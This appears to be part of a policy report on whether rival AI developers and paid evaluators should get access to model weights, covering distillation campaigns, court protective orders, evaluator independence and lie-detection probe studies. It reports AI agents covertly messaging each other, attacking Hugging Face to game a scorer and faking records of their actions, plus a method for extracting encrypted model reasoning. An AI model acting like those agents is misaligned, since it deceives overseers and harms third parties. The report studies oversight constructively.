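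### Why Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access

On 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the two companies published their results, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. In the report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, Anthropic's spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

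OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on programming, creative writing, and requests involving self-harm and defamation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that an OpenAI spokesperson defended this as industry-standard benchmarking that helped improve safety.

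Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", but it left the scope of this exception unclear. Safety evaluation is hard to separate from product development. If OpenAI compares how Claude and GPT-5 respond to someone who mentions suicide, it is doing a safety evaluation. If it then adjusts GPT-5 to respond more like Claude, it has used Claude to improve a competing product, though most people would welcome the change. The actuaries' study of critical illness posed a similar problem, because the same results could serve both public health and insurance pricing.

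### Contract terms and copying through queries

According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's current terms as of May 2026 forbid customers to reverse engineer the service or use it to build "a competing product or service" or train competing AI models. Anthropic can approve exceptions to the ban on competing. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business contract is narrower. It forbids reverse engineering and using output from OpenAI's models to develop competing AI models, apart from a "Permitted Exception". An older version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, suggests what this exception might cover. It let customers train a model to sort or classify data, so long as they kept it to themselves, and fine-tune the models OpenAI provided for that purpose.

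These rules restrict the purpose of access, so a competitor may buy access but may not use it to compete. However, a safer model is also a better product, so Anthropic's wording, read strictly, could cover a rival's safety research. The rival would then need Anthropic's approval, which would give Anthropic much the same power as a drug company that can veto requests for its trial data. Anthropic also restricts applicants by location, and does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

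Neither kind of rule has stopped copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer.

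According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and to grade other answers. Anthropic also said that MiniMax focused on programming and the use of software tools, and that it redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and stated that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

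Later that month OpenAI described a cleverer method. Its models' detailed reasoning is encrypted, but Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that attackers copied the encrypted text from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that nobody broke the encryption itself. At the end of October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that both companies had trained newer models on the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

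The strength of the evidence varies. Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, but it published only a summary. OpenAI attributed the core of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, offered no evidence. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which is inconsistent with the release dates, since GPT-5 launched in August 2025 and R1 came out early that year. The accusers also have their own interests; Anthropic, for example, uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Even so, accounts from two developers and three agencies make it likely that large-scale copying took place.

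Developers have few good remedies. OpenAI's contract lets it suspend a customer and take disputes to arbitration, but this is little threat to a foreign company that signed up under false names. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI companies, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Martindale adds that it would be even harder to stop a competitor from buying records of other people's conversations with a model.

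Some of the defences could harm honest research. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A safety team that sends thousands of similar prompts can look like a copier, and if the developer secretly altered the answers, the team would publish false results about the model. A rival that wants to test a model therefore needs access under its own name, with a written assurance that the developer will not alter the answers.

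### Competitors as partners and hosts

Developers sometimes give competitors access to their models. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected companies use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers did. The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build their own AI models, but not OpenAI.

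Anthropic seems to have chosen companies whose software millions of people depend on, and accepted that some of them were competitors. The programme let partners use the model, but there is no public sign that it gave them the weights. Partners also have little certainty about how long such access will last, because Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to change or end a company's place in a restricted-access programme with whatever notice that programme's terms provide, which may be none.

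Cloud companies get closer to the weights because the models they host have to run on their computers. According to the same terms, Google hosts and manages Claude on its Vertex AI service, and Amazon does so on Bedrock. Google therefore operates a leading competitor's model while developing Gemini. In 2026 Anthropic also announced a deal for computing capacity with SpaceX, whose xAI business makes the rival model Grok.

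The public terms for these services cover what Anthropic can see of customers' data, but not what a cloud company's engineers can see of Claude. Private contracts presumably cover that. Google and Amazon also have reasons not to misuse any access they have. Both own stakes in Anthropic and earn money when customers use Claude, and a cloud company caught copying one client's secrets would alarm its other clients.

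These arrangements show that a developer will let a competitor run its weights if the price and safeguards are acceptable. They are weaker evidence for giving a rival's researchers access, because researchers would examine how the model works, which a host doesn't need to do.

### What a rival could learn from the weights

A rival can learn what a model does by sending it queries, and can collect the answers to train on. With a copy of the weights, it could collect as many answers as its computers could produce, and the developer would have no account to close. It could also read the model's full reasoning without the decryption trick, and see the probability the model assigned to every possible next word, which is more useful for training a copy than seeing only the word the model produced.

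The weights would also reveal the model's design, including the number and size of its layers. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who sees word probabilities can already work out some of this. But a rival with the weights could also examine how the model represents ideas internally, compare two versions to see what a round of training changed, or continue training the finished model and sell the result.

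A model's weights would not give a rival developer a list of the training data or a record of failed experiments, although the model may reproduce some passages it has memorised.

In a secure environment, the rival could not copy the weights, but its researchers would still remember what they learned. If they noticed an unusual design that made the model faster, checks on their files would not stop them from describing it to colleagues.

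### How courts let a rival's experts see secrets

Courts have dealt with this problem for decades, because companies that sue their competitors often need to see confidential documents. In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), a dispute over steel imports, a lower court had refused to let steelmakers' in-house lawyers see other companies' confidential information. The appeals court ruled that judges should not exclude lawyers just because they are employees, and should instead ask whether each lawyer takes part in "competitive decisionmaking". This means advising on decisions, such as pricing or product design, that information about a competitor could influence.

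The test is based on what a person does at work, which makes it more precise than an ordinary applicant rule. A lawyer who handles only lawsuits may pass, but an equally honest one who sits in on product meetings will fail. The court was concerned that people can't easily keep what they learned in confidence out of the advice they give later.

Judges usually put such limits in a protective order, which sets out who may see which documents and for what purpose. The federal court for northern California, which hears many technology cases, publishes a model order for highly sensitive material. Each side may hire outside experts, but they can't be past or current employees of either party or of a party's competitor. The other side normally learns who they are beforehand and can object. Experts read source code in a secured room on a computer without internet access and can print only limited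 extracts.

Recent AI lawsuits have used similar rooms. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright agreed to inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. The same arrangements could also work for a rival developer inspecting a model's internals.

Under the model order, a rival's own safety researchers could not see the material, even if they had little or nothing to do with products, but an outside professor working for the rival could. A judge can fine someone who breaks a protective order or hold them in contempt, whereas a developer would have to sue for breach of contract and prove what the visitor had passed on.

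### When the host can see the visitor's research

The visitor also takes a risk. A rival's safety team might bring unpublished tests, and the developer could record them as they ran. The developer could then train its model to pass those tests without making it any safer, or publish the team's findings before the team does.

When The New York Times and the Daily News inspected OpenAI's training data for their lawsuit against the company, they stored their work on a machine that OpenAI had provided. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results from it. The lawyers did not claim that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested.

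Ordinary contracts give a visiting researcher only partial protection. OpenAI promises not to improve its services using what customers type unless they agree, but it may freely use any feedback they offer. If a rival reported a flaw and suggested a fix, OpenAI might therefore be free to use the fix. For some models, Anthropic reserves the right to keep and review a customer's inputs and outputs for safety, even if it has otherwise agreed not to store that customer's data. This is a sensible way to catch criminals, but it would also let Anthropic read a competitor's research.

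### A rival asks to study deception

Suppose a developer's new model sometimes conceals what it has done. A rival's safety team asks to study this in a secure environment that the developer runs. The team wants to record the model's internal states while it gives honest and dishonest answers, train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart, and alter some of those states to see whether the model stops lying. The team also promises to publish its method and results.

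The table applies the rules for other data to this request, with "AI safety research" in place of health research where necessary.

| Rule | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank's access test | admit | the research is in the public interest, and the team will publish |
| Care Act 2014 | admit | the purpose is not solely commercial |
| YODA | uncertain | the science qualifies, but the lead researcher works for a competitor |
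| Vivli or CSDR, where the company has a veto | the developer can refuse | competitive risk |
| European Health Data Space | admit, with conditions | companies may apply, and a public body weighs trade secrets |
| Australia's framework | refuse, if rivals take the place of insurers | it excludes the industry most likely to misuse the data |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | refuse | the team is not independent from commercial interests |
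| Northern California's model protective order | refuse the team, admit outside experts | they are a competitor's employees |

The rules that would admit the team exist mainly to protect patients, and this study involves no patients. The developer worries that the applicant will learn how to build a better product, a risk that the vetoes and the protective order address. A separate objection, which comes from the Digital Services Act, is that people may not believe what one company reports about another. An access committee that applied only the UK Biobank test would overlook both problems.

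It would also need to know how much access the study requires. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies by four openly available language models. They first gave the probes only the model's reply, then added word probabilities, and then added internal states one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Access to that first layer mattered most. More examples and larger probes helped modestly. Deeper access did not always help when the probes faced kinds of lie they had not been trained on.

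This suggests that the developer could start by providing recordings from a single layer, with plenty of examples, and keep the rest of the model closed. However, the probes were small, and a better method might use more layers. The rival's team also wants to know why the model lies, and recordings would not be enough for that because the team has to alter the model's internal states.

Another experiment suggests that a team limited to queries can miss a problem it might find with more access. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked teams who did not know the aim to investigate. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. The training data may have helped the successful team as much as the weights did, so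 the experiment doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

If the developer agreed, it should let the team take out error rates and charts but no raw internal states. The trained probe should also stay inside the environment, because it contains information about the model. ONS similarly does not let researchers export models trained on government records. Other researchers could then check the result by running the probe inside the environment.

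### Separate staff, reciprocal access or an intermediary

The rival could promise to keep the visiting team apart from the people who build its products. Under the test from *U.S. Steel*, the team would exclude anyone who advises on training or product design. But at an AI developer, safety research often feeds into training. For example, OpenAI used its safety research to reduce hallucinations and flattery in GPT-5. A researcher who discovers why a competitor's model lies will want to fix the same fault in their employer's model, and the public would benefit if they did.

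Keeping the researchers away from product work for a year or two afterwards would protect the secrets better. Northern California's model order has a similar two-year rule for people who see a competitor's technical secrets and might then help draft patents in the same field. But few good researchers would accept a break that long in a field that changes every month, and the developer could not easily check whether they kept to it. Staff separation is therefore a useful extra condition but a poor substitute for limiting what the team can see.

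Reciprocal access gives each company something to lose, because if one misuses what it sees or publishes an unfair report, the other can do the same. This probably helped in 2025. The arrangement works best between equals, because a developer with a much stronger model has more to lose, and one that already publishes its weights has little extra to offer. Two companies with the same weakness might also judge each other leniently, so outsiders should be able to repeat the tests.

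A neutral intermediary could let a rival test a developer's model without either company having to show its secrets to the other. The rival would write the tests, the intermediary would run them on the model, and the rival would receive only approved results. The developer would not see the tests until the study was over. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute might act as the intermediary. OpenAI named the institute and its American counterpart as places where independent evaluators could help with shared testing tools.

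Having an intermediary run the analysis would suit researchers who know what they are looking for, but it would be slow and frustrating for those who want to follow up an unexpected result, because the intermediary would have to approve and run each new step. The rival could instead pay a university researcher with the right skills to work inside the environment, as courts allow in lawsuits. That researcher would also have a conflict of interest, and should be free to publish without the rival's approval.

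### What competition law allows

Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and regulators worry when competitors exchange information such as future prices. Sharing published safety results for models already on sale should raise few concerns, because customers and other developers can read them too. But a rival's team working inside a secure environment might learn about launch dates, running costs or the abilities of an unreleased model, so the access agreement should keep this information from them.

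Two developers would take a greater antitrust risk if they studied each other's models and then agreed to delay releasing both. They might have a good safety reason, but a regulator could still treat the delay as an agreement to hold back products. US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so companies have less official advice to rely on.

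A developer that decides on its own to refuse a rival access to its model weights is usually within its rights, because courts in the United States and the EU make companies share with competitors only in exceptional cases. However, if several leading developers set up a shared testing scheme and jointly excluded a smaller competitor, the exclusion could look like a boycott. Publishing the criteria for access and having an outside party decide who meets them would make this easier to avoid.

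### Should developers exclude rivals outright?

There is a strong case for refusing rival AI developers access to model weights. A holder of health records does best to exclude only applicants whose ordinary business is a prohibited use. Rival developers meet that test because they build competing models, which is the use developers most want to prohibit. If a rival broke such a rule, nobody could prove that its new model was better because of something its researchers had noticed in another developer's model. Past campaigns to copy models also show that contracts don't deter every competitor, although the companies involved lied to get access and an approved team would have given its real name.

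Researchers outside rival companies can do some of the work. Goyal, Cen and Ho, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, studied lying using models that anyone can download. People would also have more reason to trust a finding that a model is unsafe if it came from a university rather than a company that sells an alternative.

The argument for giving rivals access is that they have much of the expertise. Only a few companies have trained the most advanced models, so only their staff have seen how such models go wrong during training, and they may never have shared their best tests. A developer that excludes rivals may miss a danger that a competitor would have recognised at once.

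So far, the public evidence for this reply comes from querying models. In 2025 both companies learned useful things about each other's models without access to their internals. That is a good reason to repeat the exercise with newer models, but it does not show that rivals need the weights. The best argument for allowing more than queries is the study of deception, where internal access seems to help most.

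On balance, developers should not give a rival's employees the weights or let them explore a model's internals freely. They should let rivals test models through queries with the outer safeguards relaxed, and let an intermediary or outside experts run a rival's tests on the internals. If the developer objects to a study, someone else should decide whether it goes ahead, since the developer could use "competitive risk" as an excuse to refuse a study that might embarrass it. The contract should also include the exception for safety testing and a procedure for using it, so that a dispute over programming tools can't end a study halfway through.

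## Paid evaluation firms asking for access to model weights

Outside evaluators do not usually build competing models, so a developer has less to fear from them than from a rival. But they often need something from the company they are evaluating, such as a fee, an invitation to evaluate again or a buyer for their own business. Their independence matters more now that AI developers have pledged, in a September 2026 White House accord, to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

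### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluator is METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own and how they might cause harm. Apollo Research specialises in scheming. Irregular, a for-profit company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named all three among the groups that had tested its o3 model, and said outside assessors had received early versions and final candidates.

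| Evaluator | Legal form | Money and products | Recent access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | non-profit | donations; free use of developers' models | a team inside Anthropic; a pilot at OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | founded as a non-profit | offers a product called Watcher | six staff at OpenAI for four months |
| Irregular | for-profit | investors and fees from developers | tests of OpenAI's o3 before release |
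| Transluce | non-profit | offers Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents | six weeks on site at OpenAI |
| Goodfire | for-profit | investors, including Anthropic in 2025 | a pilot at OpenAI |

Access has improved quickly. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2025, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for the METR team. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with a pilot for METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

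OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the terms of the company's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. There is no public sign that either company has let an evaluator take away a copy of its leading models' weights.

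Developers also choose who tests them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. At about the same time, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a group that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a developer that could refuse one evaluator and invite another would not persuade many people that its models were safe.

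### How evaluators come to depend on developers

A developer that pays for its own evaluation may respond to a harsh report by hiring a different evaluator next time. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic was right to admit this, but the conflict remains as long as it pays the evaluator.

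A developer can also pay for the test itself. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for AI models. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the work until December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

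Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch had set some aside that OpenAI could not see. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it, and it scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and probably used less computing power, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. But people had good reason to doubt the first score, because OpenAI had reported it and had most of the answers.

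Share ownership can create conflicts of interest. A researcher who leaves a developer to join an evaluator may still own stock that would lose value after a bad report. A developer may also own part of the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A small investor may have no influence over Goodfire's work, but OpenAI would want to know what information investors receive.

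Meta's investment in Scale AI shows how seriously developers take this risk. Scale supplied training data to many AI developers, ranked their models, and knew some customers' plans. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake, and Scale's chief executive left to work for Meta. OpenAI confirmed it was winding down its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to do the same, even though Meta's shares carried no votes.

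An AI developer may also buy an evaluator outright. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo. Companies use Promptfoo's software to test AI systems for security weaknesses, including systems that run on other developers' models. Founders who hope for such an offer have a reason not to offend likely buyers. A buyer acquires the evaluator's staff and records as well as its software, so an access agreement should end when the evaluator changes hands, and should require it to return or destroy what it holds under the agreement before then.

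Some evaluators also sell products, and that income makes them less dependent on any one developer. However, a team that learns how one company's model hides its mistakes could use that knowledge to improve a tool it sells to another company. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several developers may unintentionally pass on knowledge.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a hacking incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which takes no funding from leading developers, replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials argue that the field is small and that former employees make good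 evaluators. They are probably right, which is a reason to disclose such ties and keep people away from the files those ties affect.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

That incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some had been given impossible tasks, and they seem to have been looking for clues about how to fool the automatic scorer.

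OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done, including the models' written reasoning.

The investigators had to answer seven agreed questions about what the agents did, how they worked together and why. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Goyal and colleagues add that they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

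OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms of their work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but disclosing redactions is much better than leaving them unmentioned.

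METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. This is a weak inducement because METR could not spend it on anything else. Its need for future invitations matters more. METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its findings.

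The unusually candid footnote is strong evidence that an evaluator can refuse all fees and still depend on the company it examines. METR still reported unfavorable findings, including that agents had faked part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The bigger weakness was METR's limited scope. According to Fortune (2026), one of the main points of OpenAI's own report was that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face. METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but a company's adviser cannot replace an investigator who can choose the questions and publish the answers.

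OpenAI could set these terms because no law required an outside inquiry. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger California's reporting rules for AI developers, which cover a narrow group of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

Access to the weights would not have solved most of these problems. The agreed questions were about what the agents had done, and the transcripts were the right evidence for that. The investigators would have needed to run the prototype to find out whether it would do the same thing again, but they could have done so by querying it.

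### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

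The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. One proposal was to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. This is sensible, but it would not stop someone from moving to a rival the following month. Another was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also show the developer which tests to prepare for, and staff might speak less freely with a colleague in the room.

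Another person told Reuters that the information a developer most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Anthropic, for example, lists details of computing power and training among the things it cannot make public. An evaluator might conclude that the way Anthropic trained a model made it dangerous, but have to leave out that explanation.

Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but later reporting is consistent with their account. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

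Apollo Research is studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo negotiated OpenAI's agreement to let it publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Because Apollo could disclose these limits, readers will know not to treat a failure to find problems as proof of safety.

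Drug companies that share trial data through Vivli can also see a paper before publication and have confidential information removed. Developers can reasonably ask for the same. But, as with refusals of access, someone other than the developer should settle disputes about what counts as confidential.

### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly audit. Auditors measure pollution in the plant's air and waste water and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

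In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial of a different system at 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not look for lenient ones. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, higher than what plants usually paid. Soon after the auditor's visit, a separate technical team repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. These back-checks covered about a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technical team's.

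Reports under the old system were almost worthless. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing acceptable numbers. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

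Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the central fund paid it and the plant had not chosen it. Dishonest individuals were therefore not the main cause of the false reports. A data holder that vets evaluators only for their reputation could pick an honest firm and still get a false report.

Plants' emissions also fell under the new system, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The plants probably expected the regulator to act on accurate reports, since it could fine them or shut them down.

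The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund might achieve much less.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund could pay evaluators a fee that did not depend on their findings. This would help a firm like Irregular, which earns money from developers, but would do little for METR, which already refuses fees but needs developers to give it access.

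For METR, assignment matters more. If an outside body chose the evaluator, a developer could not punish a critical report by inviting someone else next time. Gujarat had enough plants and auditors to use a lottery, but only a few developers train the most advanced models, and only a few groups can test them well. A lottery might send a biology specialist to study deception. The outside body could instead rotate through a short list of qualified evaluators for each subject, and the developer still would not choose.

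Back-checks would be harder for AI evaluations. Two teams measuring the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar results, but two teams testing an AI model may ask different questions, and the developer may have updated the model in between. A second team could still repeat a random sample of the first team's tests if the developer kept the original version available. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of stable access so that others can replicate results.

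Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to compare their readings with, which AI evaluators usually lack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' published safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. An honest evaluator can report that a model lies in 4% of tests, but there is no agreed standard for deciding whether that is too high.

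Most evaluators' reports also have no regulator ready to act on them. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally might make the reports more truthful, but there is less reason to expect developers to respond by changing their models, the way the factories responded by cutting their pollution.

### Rules on evaluators' independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed rules. Auditors could be for-profit or non-profit, but they would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

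The paper also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A developer could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. These are good proposals, though some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if governments required audits. The paper recommends disclosing such interests and lists its authors' employers.

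Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors rely less on what the company says and see more non-public information. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technology or organisation for this.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Like a purpose rule, this ties access to the question under study, but it does not specify which studies need access to the model's internals.

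The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers that sign it to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks. Exceptions include cases where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or where the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. "Appropriate" access under the code can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and suggest reserving white-box access for cases such as a large jump in a model's abilities. A developer could defend a narrower interpretation than theirs.

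Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to set audit requirements for leading AI companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test models before release. Such a body could collect fees and assign evaluators, as the Gujarat scheme did, but only if the developers that paid for it could not control its choices.

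For now, most of these protections are voluntary. OpenAI's pilot has rules on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and disputes, which is encouraging, but OpenAI chose all four evaluators.

### When an evaluator needs to see inside the model

A developer may ask why an evaluator needs more than ordinary queries. Goyal and colleagues ran three experiments that bear on this question, including one on lie detection. In each, they trained probes to do the auditor's job and varied how much of the model the probe had access to, how many examples it was given and how large the probe was.

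For the second and third tasks in this table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the first task, the measure is the error in the probe's estimate, so a larger fall is better.

| Task | Models tested | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
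| Detect a developer that passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | score rose by about 0.19 from 0.5 | helped up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies | four language models | first internal layer added 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less each | added 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with one or more |

An evaluator can therefore do well with queries alone when testing whether a model treats men and women differently, if it can send enough of them, because the model's answers contain the information it needs. A developer has a good case for refusing to reveal internals for this kind of audit, but it should then allow plenty of queries.

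The second task is the most relevant to a developer that might cheat. An evaluator could send a question to the developer's server and get back a safer answer that the model gave to a different question. A probe given only the answers could not detect this, however much data it had. Access to internal layers helped because a developer would have to fake many consistent numbers instead of one answer. The models were tiny, with five inputs each, so the result may not carry over to a large language model.

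In lie detection, more data partly made up for less access. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no internal layers. With access to the layer nearest the output, they scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for a Mistral model but only 0.08 for a Google model, so a rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

These probes were much less reliable on lies they had not trained on, where their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and all the data. In one test, a model gave a different answer from its usual one because the user had said something that suggested harm. Probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on that test. More access sometimes made results worse, perhaps because the probes learned details of the original lies that did not apply to new ones.

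An evaluator can't know in advance what kind of lie a new model will tell, so these results are a reason not to treat internal access as a reliable lie detector. But Goyal and colleagues did not test whether a skilled team could use internals to find out why a model lied, so the results do not show that internals are useless.

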